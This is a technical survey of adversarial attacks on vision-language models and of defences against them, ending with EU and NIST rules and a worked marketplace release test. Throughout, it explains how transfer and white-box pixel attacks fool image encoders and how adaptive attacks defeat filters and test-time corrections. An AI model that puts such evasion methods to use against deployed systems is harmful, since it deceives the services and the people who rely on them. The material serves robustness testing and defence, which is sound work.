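People who prefer transfer tests base their case on what outsiders can do. *PubDef* (2023) evaluates defences against attacks from publicly available models, which it treats as a separate threat from white-box and query attacks. Nie and colleagues consider transfer attacks especially practical because they need little feedback from the target.

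Carlini and colleagues would test with full access to the model, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Within a given budget, a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the converse is false. They consider failed attacks strong evidence of robustness only if someone has adapted those attacks to the defence.

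The two camps are largely measuring different things. A transfer test estimates what an attacker can do with today's surrogates, and a white-box test estimates how much worse it could get. In the retrieval experiments, those figures were 56% and nearly 100%. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protects a model to some extent, but a leak or a better surrogate could suddenly remove that protection. If a product contains a frozen public encoder, the attacker can already compute most of the gradients that matter, so a white-box test of that encoder is the realistic one.

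White-box testers need transfer attacks too. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so if transferred images fool a model more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack is flawed. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion, and Athalye and colleagues use it as a sign that gradients are unusable.

The objection that small pixel budgets are unrealistic applies to both camps, since they usually use the same budgets. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found it unclear how the standard rules apply to vision models in actual use. A company that wants to estimate its risk should first consider who might want to deceive its system and what they can submit. It can then decide whether to test pixel attacks and which other manipulations to add.

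### What a certified guarantee adds

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a given limit alters the model's answer for a particular input. Failed attacks can't prove this, because an attack that nobody has invented yet might succeed.

Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain a certificate for a large network. The developer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that the model gives the right answer on a noisy copy with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. The most common answer then stays right for every change shorter than

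$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel shifts.

The rule of three is useful here because the noise is random. If the model is right on all 1,000 noisy copies, then $p$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.997)$ is about 2.75. With noise of a quarter of the intensity range, $r$ is 0.69. If each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image shifts by $\epsilon$, the total length of the change is $388\epsilon$. The certificate therefore covers shifts of up to about 0.45/255 in every value, less than a quarter of the smallest budget in the retrieval tests. More noise would extend the guarantee, but noise this strong already hides much of a photograph's detail. The guarantee also applies only to the whole procedure,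 with its thousand runs per picture, and not to the original encoder.

No one can prove that a query is safe within a limit if an attack has already succeeded within that limit. RAO's white-box success rate against the standard retrieval models is at least 99.7%, so at most 0.3% of queries could have a valid certificate for 2/255 and one changed word. A developer would have to change the model to certify more queries than that.

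Robustness to caption changes, with the image held fixed, is easier to prove than robustness to image changes. A ten-word caption with ten permitted substitutes per word has only 100 one-word variants, so a tester can try them all. This shows whether the model withstands every one-word substitution on the list for that caption and image. Robustness is harder to prove when the model gives free-form answers, because the developer must first define which differently worded descriptions count as the same answer.

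Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness to attacks where proofs are available, but note that most proof methods work only on networks designed for them. In 2019, the estimated robustness of the best defences without proofs was often orders of magnitude higher than the robustness anyone could prove. Croce and Hein judged a year later that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training under large changes to the input. Both judgements concern image classifiers.

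Carlini and colleagues also point out that a proof usually covers a specific set of test images, not the next picture a customer uploads. Smoothing can certify that picture too, but this takes another thousand runs of the model. Even then, a certificate for small pixel changes would not stop an insurance customer from sending a photograph of someone else's car.

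## Training and defending models with what the tests find

A developer who knows how a model fails can retrain it or add a defence that cleans or corrects suspicious images. Retraining has worked better against attackers who know about the fix, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Most published results cover much smaller pixel changes than the 16/255 that researchers use on commercial models.

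### Training on the worst change

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,c\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the image encoder with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a training image, $c$ is its correct class or caption, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The inner step searches for the change $\delta$, within the budget $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss under the current weights. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The new weights have new weak points, so the search starts again with the next batch.

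In adversarial training, the search for the worst change to each image usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), limited to a few steps because it has to run on every image. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two steps. Each step and the weight update need their own gradients, so training takes about three times as much computation as usual. A search this short can also miss the worst change.

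Adversarial training on all 400 million of CLIP's training pairs would take a great deal of computation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, cite attempts at adversarial pre-training from scratch but describe them as computationally intensive. Most researchers instead use adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from the finished model and needs about a million images or fewer. They usually leave the text encoder unchanged, so they mainly have to decide what the image encoder should preserve while it learns to resist the attack.

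### What each objective preserves

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares each altered image with a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the encoder to keep the right text closest. This preserves what the encoder needs to sort images into those classes, but the loss does not protect other content, such as the colour of the dog's collar. PMG-AFT, a later method, adds a penalty if the class probabilities drift from those of the original CLIP.

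FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues presented in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original encoder. The new encoder learns to give the altered image the vector that the original gave the clean one. This is convenient for MLLMs, because the language model has already learned to use the original vectors. A developer can replace the encoder and keep the rest of the model. The new encoder also inherits the original's mistakes, including any confusion between similar objects.

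Xing and colleagues argue that training CLIP on class labels differs too much from how it was first trained. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses one million image-text pairs from the web. It alters all the images in a batch together to raise the contrastive loss, then trains the encoder to match each altered image with its own caption. The full version adds separate penalties for changes in the image's vector and in its match scores, measured against both the clean image and the original CLIP.

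Even without the penalties, AdvFLYP beat TeCoA by about 3 percentage points on both clean and attacked images. The penalty on match scores mainly helped with attacked images, while the penalty on vectors mainly helped with clean ones. The web data also seems to make the robustness less specific to one dataset. PMG-AFT, which was trained on ImageNet, was right on 39% of attacked ImageNet pictures, compared with 31% for AdvFLYP. But AdvFLYP was ahead by 0.3 to 1.5 points on each of four ImageNet variants, including one made of sketches.

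SAFT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, addresses a weakness in the inner search. They altered pictures from six animal classes to make them less similar to "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Every change did this, but only 64.8% also reduced the similarity to richer descriptions, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. The share was 28.6% with a measure that compares such descriptions with separate regions of the picture. An encoder trained on these changes may learn to resist only attacks on that one phrase.

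SAFT has a language model describe each class, keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name, and alters the image to reduce its average similarity to them. The selection removes false descriptions, such as a dog with wings. It raised average accuracy under attack from 33.6% to 35.4%.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, found that models trained with TeCoA, PMG-AFT or FARE did poorly when attacks targeted a broad category, for instance by preventing the model from recognising a horse as any kind of equine. These attacks also caused errors on the specific classes. Their method trains on both levels at once, and on further levels above them. It arranges the classes in a hyperbolic space, with broad categories near the centre and specific ones further out, where there is much more room.

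### The price in clean accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent for versions of CLIP with the same architecture, fine-tuned at 1/255. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks. Each study averaged accuracy over its own set of 14 or 15 datasets. SAFT's training images came from Tiny-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet.

| Study | Model | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
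|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Original CLIP | 62.0 | 3.1 | under 0.1 |
| | TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| | FARE | 59.5 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| | AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| | SAFT | 55.3 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| Dong and colleagues | TeCoA | 52.6 | 38.9 | 37.6 |
| | FARE | 59.7 | 37.9 | 37.2 |
| | Hierarchical | 62.1 | 44.3 | 42.7 |

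Robustness scores can be compared safely only within a study. Xing and colleagues trained FARE on ImageNet, as did Dong and colleagues, and the two versions have nearly the same average clean accuracy. Yet on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, Xing's version was right 21% of the time and Dong's 65%. The length of the attack cannot explain the gap, because Dong and colleagues used the longer attack, 20 steps instead of ten, and still got the higher score.

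The hierarchical method also looks less impressive compared with AoS, a 2025 method missing from the table. AoS reached 61.7% on clean images and 43.9% under PGD, each about half a point below the hierarchical method. But AoS needs many more altered copies of images and texts, so the newer hierarchical method may get a similar result with less computation.

Some loss of clean accuracy is to be expected. Ilyas and colleagues argued that faint patterns that an attack can reverse may still help a model classify ordinary pictures. An encoder that learns to ignore these patterns loses that help.

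Whether the exchange pays depends partly on how many pictures attackers alter. If $q$ is that share, $C$ the clean accuracy and $R$ the accuracy under attack, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R$$

Based on the AutoAttack results, the full version of AdvFLYP does better than the original CLIP once the share of altered pictures, $q$, exceeds about 14%. Few services receive close to that many, so the usual argument for fine-tuning is that a mistake an attacker chooses does more harm than an ordinary one.

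A model can also improve under attack and still perform too poorly for its intended use. Dong and colleagues applied their method to a version of CLIP for chest X-rays and tested it on the public ChestX-ray14 collection. They measured how well the model ranked X-rays with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.727 on clean images and 0.563 under attack.

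### Text encoders and joint training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that robust image encoders do not protect against altered captions. They trained robust text encoders to keep the vector of a caption with changed characters close to that of the original caption, an objective much like FARE's.

The hierarchical method alters images and text together during training. Its text changes are tiny shifts in the numbers that represent the words, not real word swaps. Dong and colleagues tested the trained model with attacks that do swap words. Its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 41.8%, compared with 36.2% for TeCoA. Under Set-level Guidance Attack, which changes both image and text, it was 31.1%, compared with 25.1%. The two methods differ in many other ways, so joint training may account for only part of the gain.

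Dong and colleagues also applied the method to BLIP and tested retrieval on Flickr30K, as the transfer studies do. With it, BLIP found a correct caption for 90.8% of clean pictures and 57.9% of pictures altered with a 20-step PGD attack. The figures for TeCoA were 87.5% and 54.4%.

### From diagnosis to remedy

Diagnostic tests can suggest what to train on, but few researchers have used a finding to repair a model and then repeated the test. The table lists the main pairings of findings and repairs, with the evidence for each.

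| Finding | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes upset the image encoder | Adversarial fine-tuning of that encoder | Experiments on more than a dozen datasets, mostly at 1/255 to 4/255 |
| Captions that stay true get very different vectors | Adversarial fine-tuning of the text encoder | Experiments with changed characters |
| Attacks on broad categories succeed | Hierarchical training | Experiments, with a small lead over AoS |
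| Attacks on one phrase miss other descriptions | Training against several descriptions (SAFT) | Experiments, with a lead that shrinks under AutoAttack |
| Attacks from one surrogate family succeed unusually often | Training on examples from that family | Experiments on image classifiers; plausible for VLP models |
| Attacks on named objects add many failures | Training that keeps the vectors of image regions stable | Plausible |

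The hierarchical method is the clearest example of a test result leading to a defense, because Dong and colleagues first found the weakness on broad categories and then trained on it. SAFT took a similar approach. It builds on an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, and both train the encoder to focus on the parts of a picture that match the text. SAFT beat TGA-ZSR by 3.9 points under a 100-step PGD attack but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack.

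Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a direct precedent for training on transferred examples. They used several fixed, already trained classifiers to generate altered images, then added those images to the training data of a new classifier. A classifier that trains only on quick, one-step attacks against itself can learn to make its own gradients misleading without becoming robust, but changes computed on other models do not depend on those gradients. The resulting ImageNet classifiers resisted transferred attacks much better. They remained weak against white-box attacks with many steps, and stronger transfer methods later overcame much of their resistance to transferred attacks.

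A developer of a vision-language model could train it on adversarial images made by attacking CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. AdvFLYP, SAFT and the hierarchical method instead attack the model being trained. Training on images from surrogate encoders could teach the model patterns specific to those encoders, so the developer should keep at least one encoder family out of training and use it only for testing.

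### Defences at 1/255, tests at 16/255

In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) ran the same white-box attack on several fine-tuned models at increasing budgets. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 12 datasets.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 43.2 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
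| PMG-AFT | 45.7 | 30.7 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 54.4 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three fine-tuned models are nearly as vulnerable at 8/255 as the original CLIP. This may be because the largest drop in similarity is approximately $\epsilon\sum_j|g_j|$, so an attacker with 16/255 can cause sixteen times the drop possible at 1/255. If fine-tuning makes the gradients four times smaller, the drop at 16/255 is still four times as large as the one that defeats the original CLIP at 1/255.

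Training at a larger budget is the obvious answer, but the drawbacks grow quickly as the budget increases. Dong and colleagues trained and tested their hierarchical method at four budgets.

| Budget in training and testing | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62.1 | 44.3 | 42.7 |
| 2/255 | 52.3 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| 3/255 | 44.3 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| 4/255 | 38.8 | 19.0 | 14.7 |

The model trained at 1/255 was right on 9.9% of pictures when the PGD attack had a budget of 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised that to 19.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 23 points. The commercial tests allow changes four times as large as 4/255.

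These results do not predict how a fine-tuned encoder would perform inside a commercial product. The attacks in both tables had full access to the encoder, whereas the commercial tests use attacks transferred from other models and count a success only when the model outputs the wrong content the attacker chose. A model that fails every white-box attack at 16/255 might still resist many transferred images. To find out, a developer could put a FARE or AdvFLYP encoder into an open MLLM and run O-Attack on it at 16/255. The surrogates should include both ordinary and adversarially fine-tuned encoders, since an attacker could download either kind. Without such a test, a robustness figure at 1/255 is little evidence of how well a model would resist attacks like those on GPT-5.4 or Claude.

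### Filtering the picture

A filter changes every incoming picture and is meant to damage the attack more than the content. The model needs no retraining, so a company can put a filter in front of one it only rents. Jia and colleagues tested six filters on pictures altered at 16/255. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of three attacks on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs each.

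| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| Reduction to 4 bits per colour | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| Median filter | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

Reducing the colours to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 units apart on a scale from 0 to 255. A shift of 16 units moves a colour value to a different level about 94% of the time, so the rounding doesn't remove most of the attack. Total-variation minimisation makes neighbouring pixels more alike. ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks designed to reconstruct the clean picture.

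The median filter replaces each colour value with the middle one of the nine in a 3 by 3 square, which removes patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. It takes almost no computing, yet it did about as well as the two networks. This result may depend on the pictures in the test being small. In a large photograph that the service later shrinks, the attack could use coarser patterns that a 3 by 3 filter leaves intact.

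A filter's measured effectiveness depends on the attack used to test it. DISCO cut M-Attack-V2's success rate by more than half but IAU-FOA's by less than a third. Even with DISCO, IAU-FOA succeeded almost as often as M-Attack-V2 did with no filter. The test measured only attack success, which a filter could also lower by making every description vaguer, so a company should check how the filter affects descriptions of its ordinary pictures.

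The three attacks prepare for some changes to the picture, but none was designed to pass a particular filter. According to *VALD* (2026), the original M-Attack resists common defences because it uses random crops during the search. An attacker who knows the filter can also include it in the search. *DRIFT* (2025) describes two standard ways to do this. If the filter has no usable gradient, the attacker runs it normally but replaces its gradient with that of a simple stand-in. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradients over many runs. According to *DRIFT*, many filters fail under such attacks. An attacker who knows the filter could therefore probably exceed the 58.7% for DISCO.

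### Correcting the vector while the model runs

Some defences try to undo the attack as each picture arrives, without changing how the model is trained. Fu's survey, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), separates those that adapt the model to each input from those that need no training at all. Adapting can be slow. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), plain CLIP took 3.4 milliseconds per picture, while R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompt for each picture, took 176 milliseconds.

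When weak noise is added to an attacked picture, its vector moves unusually little. TTC, the method in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), relies on this property and uses CLIP's own encoder to alter the picture so that its vector moves away from where the attack left it. In the original tests on 16 datasets, TTC consistently improved accuracy on attacked pictures, with little loss of accuracy on clean ones.

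*ATAC* (2025) introduces another defence and attacks both that defence and TTC using knowledge of how they work. ATAC makes altered copies of the picture, for instance by flipping it, and measures how each copy's vector differs from the original's. If the differences point the same way, ATAC treats this as a sign of an attack and corrects the vector in that direction.

Against an ordinary PGD attack at 4/255, ATAC was right on 80.9% of attacked pictures but only 60.2% of clean ones, so the attack was less effective than leaving the pictures unchanged. The 80.9% cannot be ATAC's true robust accuracy. An attacker may always leave a picture unchanged, so accuracy under the worst allowed change can never exceed clean accuracy.

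The paper's explanation is that PGD moves the picture directly away from its correct class, so a defence that detects the direction can reverse the change. When the researchers used a targeted attack, which moves the picture towards a chosen wrong class, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets fell from 81% to 35%. Under ordinary PGD with a budget of 127.5/255, the average rose to 89%. That budget is large enough to turn every picture the same uniform grey, which no classifier could sort, so ordinary PGD was plainly not finding the worst change.

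The researchers then ran two adapted attacks on each defence. They designed three of the four and took the fourth from the TTC paper. One kind is designed to avoid triggering the correction, while the other triggers it on purpose and searches for a change that survives it. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255, averaged over six datasets.

| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 16.5 | 76.7 |
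| Avoiding the correction | 2.8 | 24.3 |
| Triggering and surviving it | 1.3 | 7.2 |

*ATAC* presents the extra computing that its defence requires of an attacker as an advantage. That computing took about 0.65 seconds per picture, compared with 0.15 seconds for TTC, so it would deter almost no one.

Malik and colleagues' defence, ReACT-CLIP, varies the strength of the correction from picture to picture. It adds weak and then stronger noise and measures how much more the picture's vector moves the second time. The larger the increase, the stronger the correction. Across 12 datasets, it was right on 58.5% of attacked pictures at an attack budget of 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. At the largest budget, it scored far above every other defence in the comparison.

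But the attacker in this test targets plain CLIP and doesn't know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard way to test such methods, and as realistic for attackers who have the public model but don't know what a company has added. That is true of some attackers, but the results show that the test does not find the worst case. Measured accuracy rises with the attack budget, while true robust accuracy cannot, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. Malik and colleagues attribute the rise to the difficulty of detecting weak attacks. An attacker who knew this could stay within 1/255 even when the rules allow more, or search for a change that does not trigger the detector.

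*Backdoor as Probe* is more encouraging on this point. Its defence edits one layer of the encoder so that attacked pictures produce a strong signal there, then corrects only the pictures that produce the signal. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, accuracy under attack was 39.6%. An attack adapted to the defence lowered it to 27.2% at the best of three settings. However, that attack had only ten steps, and the budget was a quarter of the one in the ATAC tests.

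The same paper tried three defences on LLaVA, using 100 photographs altered with M-Attack at 16/255. On a scale where the undefended model's descriptions of clean photographs score 100, its descriptions of the altered ones scored 21.1. The paper's own defence raised this to 24.6 and TTC raised it to 23.8, but ET3 lowered it to 19.4. TTC and ET3 also reduced the score on clean photographs, to 84.4 and 87.2. These methods recover many of CLIP's classifications at small budgets, but they had little effect on LLaVA's descriptions at 16/255, the budget used in commercial tests, even though the attacks were not adapted to the defences.

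### Retesting a repaired model

A developer would naturally test a repair first on the saved pictures that exposed the weakness, but also has to run the attack again from the start. The saved pictures are the easiest test to pass because they were computed for the old model or for surrogates that resembled it. Retraining changes the encoder's gradients, so those pictures may stop working even if equally small changes would still fool the new version.

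The attack used for testing also has to be a different kind from the one used in training. Xing and colleagues tested their own version of TGA-ZSR, trained on ImageNet. It classified 37.9% of pictures correctly under PGD and 38.2% under C&W, another common attack, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack at the same budget of 1/255. A developer who had stopped after the first two attacks would have ranked it among the most robust models in the comparison.

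Zhang and colleagues report 28.9% under AutoAttack for TGA-ZSR trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The difference may come from the training data or a fault in one of the implementations. It also matters for SAFT, which uses TGA-ZSR's loss by default. Some of Zhang and colleagues' AutoAttack results are hard to explain. On pictures of cars, PMG-AFT scored 9.6% under AutoAttack and 5.5% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. An independent test of the released SAFT code would help settle this.

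A developer retesting a vision-language model should cover at least four cases:

- a white-box attack on the repaired encoder, with many more steps than the training used
- a new transfer attack, with surrogates that include robust encoders and a family kept out of training
- an attack on the complete system that takes every filter and correction into account
- attacks at larger budgets, and on captions if only the image encoder changed

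Accuracy should fall as the attack's budget grows, and reach chance when the budget is large enough to turn any picture plain grey. It should never be higher under attack than on clean pictures. If the results fail any of these checks, the attack needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions about the model.

The developer should also repeat the ordinary tests, including those of compositional understanding, because fine-tuning can damage abilities that the attack did not affect. For an MLLM, this means testing the whole model again even if only the encoder changed, because the language model may have relied on details that the new encoder no longer passes on.

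## Using the tests in a decision to release

A developer who knows how often an attack succeeds still has to decide whether that rate is low enough for release. The main American and European texts leave this decision to the developer, though they contain some rules about when to test and what makes a test credible.

### NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide to attacks on AI systems and the known defences. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, describes transfer attacks, projected gradient descent and adversarial training, but sets no perturbation budget or pass mark for images. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk because this depends on the application. It also deliberately does not cover how an organisation should decide whether to use a system.

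Some of their advice applies to the decision to release. They expect defences against only altered images, or only altered text, to fail when an attacker alters both. They recommend judging a defence on accuracy and robustness together. They also think testing before release is worthwhile even though it can't prove a system safe, because blocking the easier attacks may leave only those that need more effort or skill than most attackers can manage. They suggest that organisations may need measures beyond testing when the stakes are high.

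The guide also lists public benchmarks for attacks on AI models. Most of them, such as HarmBench and AgentDojo, test whether a model can be persuaded to behave harmfully or hijacked by instructions hidden in its data. TrustLLM includes robustness among six aspects of trust in language models. The guide doesn't describe any of the listed benchmarks as a test of small pixel changes. TrojAI, a US government research programme in which NIST takes part, studies hidden triggers planted in models, not small pixel changes. AutoAttack is the closest thing to a common test in the research on CLIP, but it covers only classification, not retrieval or written answers.

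### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the law calls adversarial examples. A separate paragraph covers errors and faults that arise without an attacker, so tests with blur or sensor noise are relevant to that paragraph.

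The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but does not specify an attack, an attack budget or a pass mark. Instead, it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the provisions and aims to inform that work.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law of July 2026, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

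Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A developer that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates. A later standard could specify how to test a system with altered images.

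Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page), and must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't mention images, so a developer could probably comply without testing the model on altered images.

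### The code of practice

Developers of these models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Its drafters state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about five to 15 companies would fall under the rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Misread photographs are not among them, but the code lists unreliable performance and the ability to process images as possible sources of risk. A company might therefore include altered images in its tests if it thought that misreading them could contribute to, say, a major accident.

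The code leaves each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. It is more specific about what makes an evaluation rigorous, with examples such as large enough samples, measures of statistical power, control of confounding variables and keeping test data out of training. Companies should also document how the test differs from real use. All of this also applies to tests that use altered images.

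Two other provisions would suit image tests. Evaluators should match their methods to the abilities of likely misusers and to the expected use, according to the summary of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Companies should also give independent evaluators access that can include gradients, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). An outside evaluator could use gradients to run a white-box attack on a commercial model's image encoder.

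### What a developer should disclose

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. If it reports that a model resisted 95% of altered images, customers need to know the attack, the surrogates, the budget and the rule for counting successes before they can use the figure. They also need the error rate on clean images and the exact model version. If the developer ran no such test, saying so in the card would help customers plan their own.

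Under the AI Act, a company that turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the legal duties for it. The original provider must then tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, according to the amended text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk use. Customers whose products are not high-risk have to negotiate for the same information.

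### A worked release test

Suppose an online marketplace has built a system that matches each photograph a seller uploads to one of 5,000 descriptions written by staff. The item then goes on sale under that description. The company made the system's image encoder by fine-tuning SigLIP, an open model. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The company first has to decide what harm it wants to avoid. A dishonest seller could alter a photograph of canvas boots so that the system lists them as leather. Buyers would pay too much and honest sellers would lose trade. Uploading someone else's photograph of leather boots would be easier, and the pixel test does nothing to prevent that. But a seller whose altered photograph still shows canvas boots can blame the marketplace for the wrong description, which is a plausible reason to prefer small pixel changes.

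The number of false listings that lead to a sale each month is roughly

$$H = M\,a\,r\,(1-c)$$

where $M$ is the number of new listings, $a$ the share with altered photographs, $r$ the attack's success rate and $c$ the share of false listings that staff catch before a sale. With 200,000 listings a month, one in 1,000 of them altered, the company faces 200 attempts. If staff catch half of the false listings, then $H = 100r$. The company decides that it can tolerate five a month, so the success rate must stay below 5%.

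This limit depends heavily on $a$, which the company can only guess before release. If ten times as many sellers cheat, the limit falls to 0.5%. The company should therefore record confirmed cases after release and recalculate the limit.

Product photographs often have plain white backgrounds, where grain is easy to see. Staff look at some altered pictures and notice the changes at a budget of 16/255 but not at 8/255. The company bases its decision on 8/255 and also tests at 4/255 and 16/255 to see how quickly failures increase with the budget. Sellers can't edit the descriptions, so the test includes no word changes.

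Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple edits like cropping, masking and blurring rather than computing gradients.

**Surrogates and attacks.** Sellers can download the original SigLIP, so it has to be one of the surrogates. The engineers add CLIP encoders with two patch sizes and run M-Attack-V2 while they develop the system. A separate team reserves a second method, such as O-Attack, and an encoder family that the engineers have not used. The team runs this held-out attack only when the engineers consider the system finished, and tells them the number of failures but not which pictures caused them. The company also runs a white-box attack to test what would happen if the fine-tuned weights leaked.

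A seller whose first attempt fails can upload another version. The testers therefore make five altered versions of each photograph and count the photograph as a failure if the system gives any of them the description the attacker chose.

As controls, the testers run the unaltered photographs and five versions with random noise of the same size. They try each attack on an ordinary CLIP model first, to make sure it works on an easy target. Staff who haven't seen the originals check that the altered photographs still show the same product.

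The company uses 1,000 photographs from 1,000 different sellers. It wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%, which by a binomial calculation allows at most 38 failures. If there are 39 or more, the company repairs the system. A system with a true failure rate of 3% will pass about 94% of the time. At 4%, it will pass only about 41% of the time, although it meets the company's limit. With 4,000 photographs, a system with a 4% failure rate would pass roughly 90% of the time.

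The system must have no more than 38 failures on the simple edits, the development attack and the held-out attack. The table shows invented results, in photographs out of 1,000, for the first version and for a version retrained on adversarial examples.

| Test at 8/255 | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs given the right description | 930 | 912 |
| Chosen wrong description: clean photographs | 2 | 2 |
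| Chosen wrong description: random noise | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen wrong description: simple edits | 12 | 14 |
| Chosen wrong description: development attack | 61 | 22 |
| Chosen wrong description: held-out attack | 94 | 35 |
| Chosen wrong description: white-box attack | 870 | 610 |

The first version fails and the retrained version passes. But the retrained version also wrongly describes 18 more of every 1,000 clean photographs, or about 3,600 more a month for honest sellers. It prevents about six false listings a month, since $H$ falls from 9.4 to 3.5. Retraining is therefore worthwhile only if a false listing does at least about 600 times as much harm as a wrong description for an honest seller.

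More checking by staff may be the better fix. People can see that the boots are canvas, so the altered pixels should not fool them. Suppose staff checked every listing in the most expensive categories, and this raised the share of false listings caught from 50% to 80%. The first version would then let through 3.8 false listings a month, or 4.4 if its true failure rate were 11%, the upper confidence limit for the held-out result. The company still has to measure the 80% by mixing altered photographs into the staff's normal work.

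The release decision doesn't depend on the white-box result, because sellers lack the fine-tuned weights. But the result does show how important it is to keep those weights secret. If they leaked and staff caught half of the false listings, 87 would still get through each month at an 87% success rate.

**Retesting.** The company repeats the test whenever it changes the encoder, the way it resizes photographs or the list of descriptions. It also retests any smaller, faster version of the model, because Vassilev and colleagues warn that storing a model's numbers at lower precision can add weaknesses. Each retest uses both the saved pictures and newly computed ones. The company also retests when researchers publish a clearly stronger attack, even if its system has not changed.

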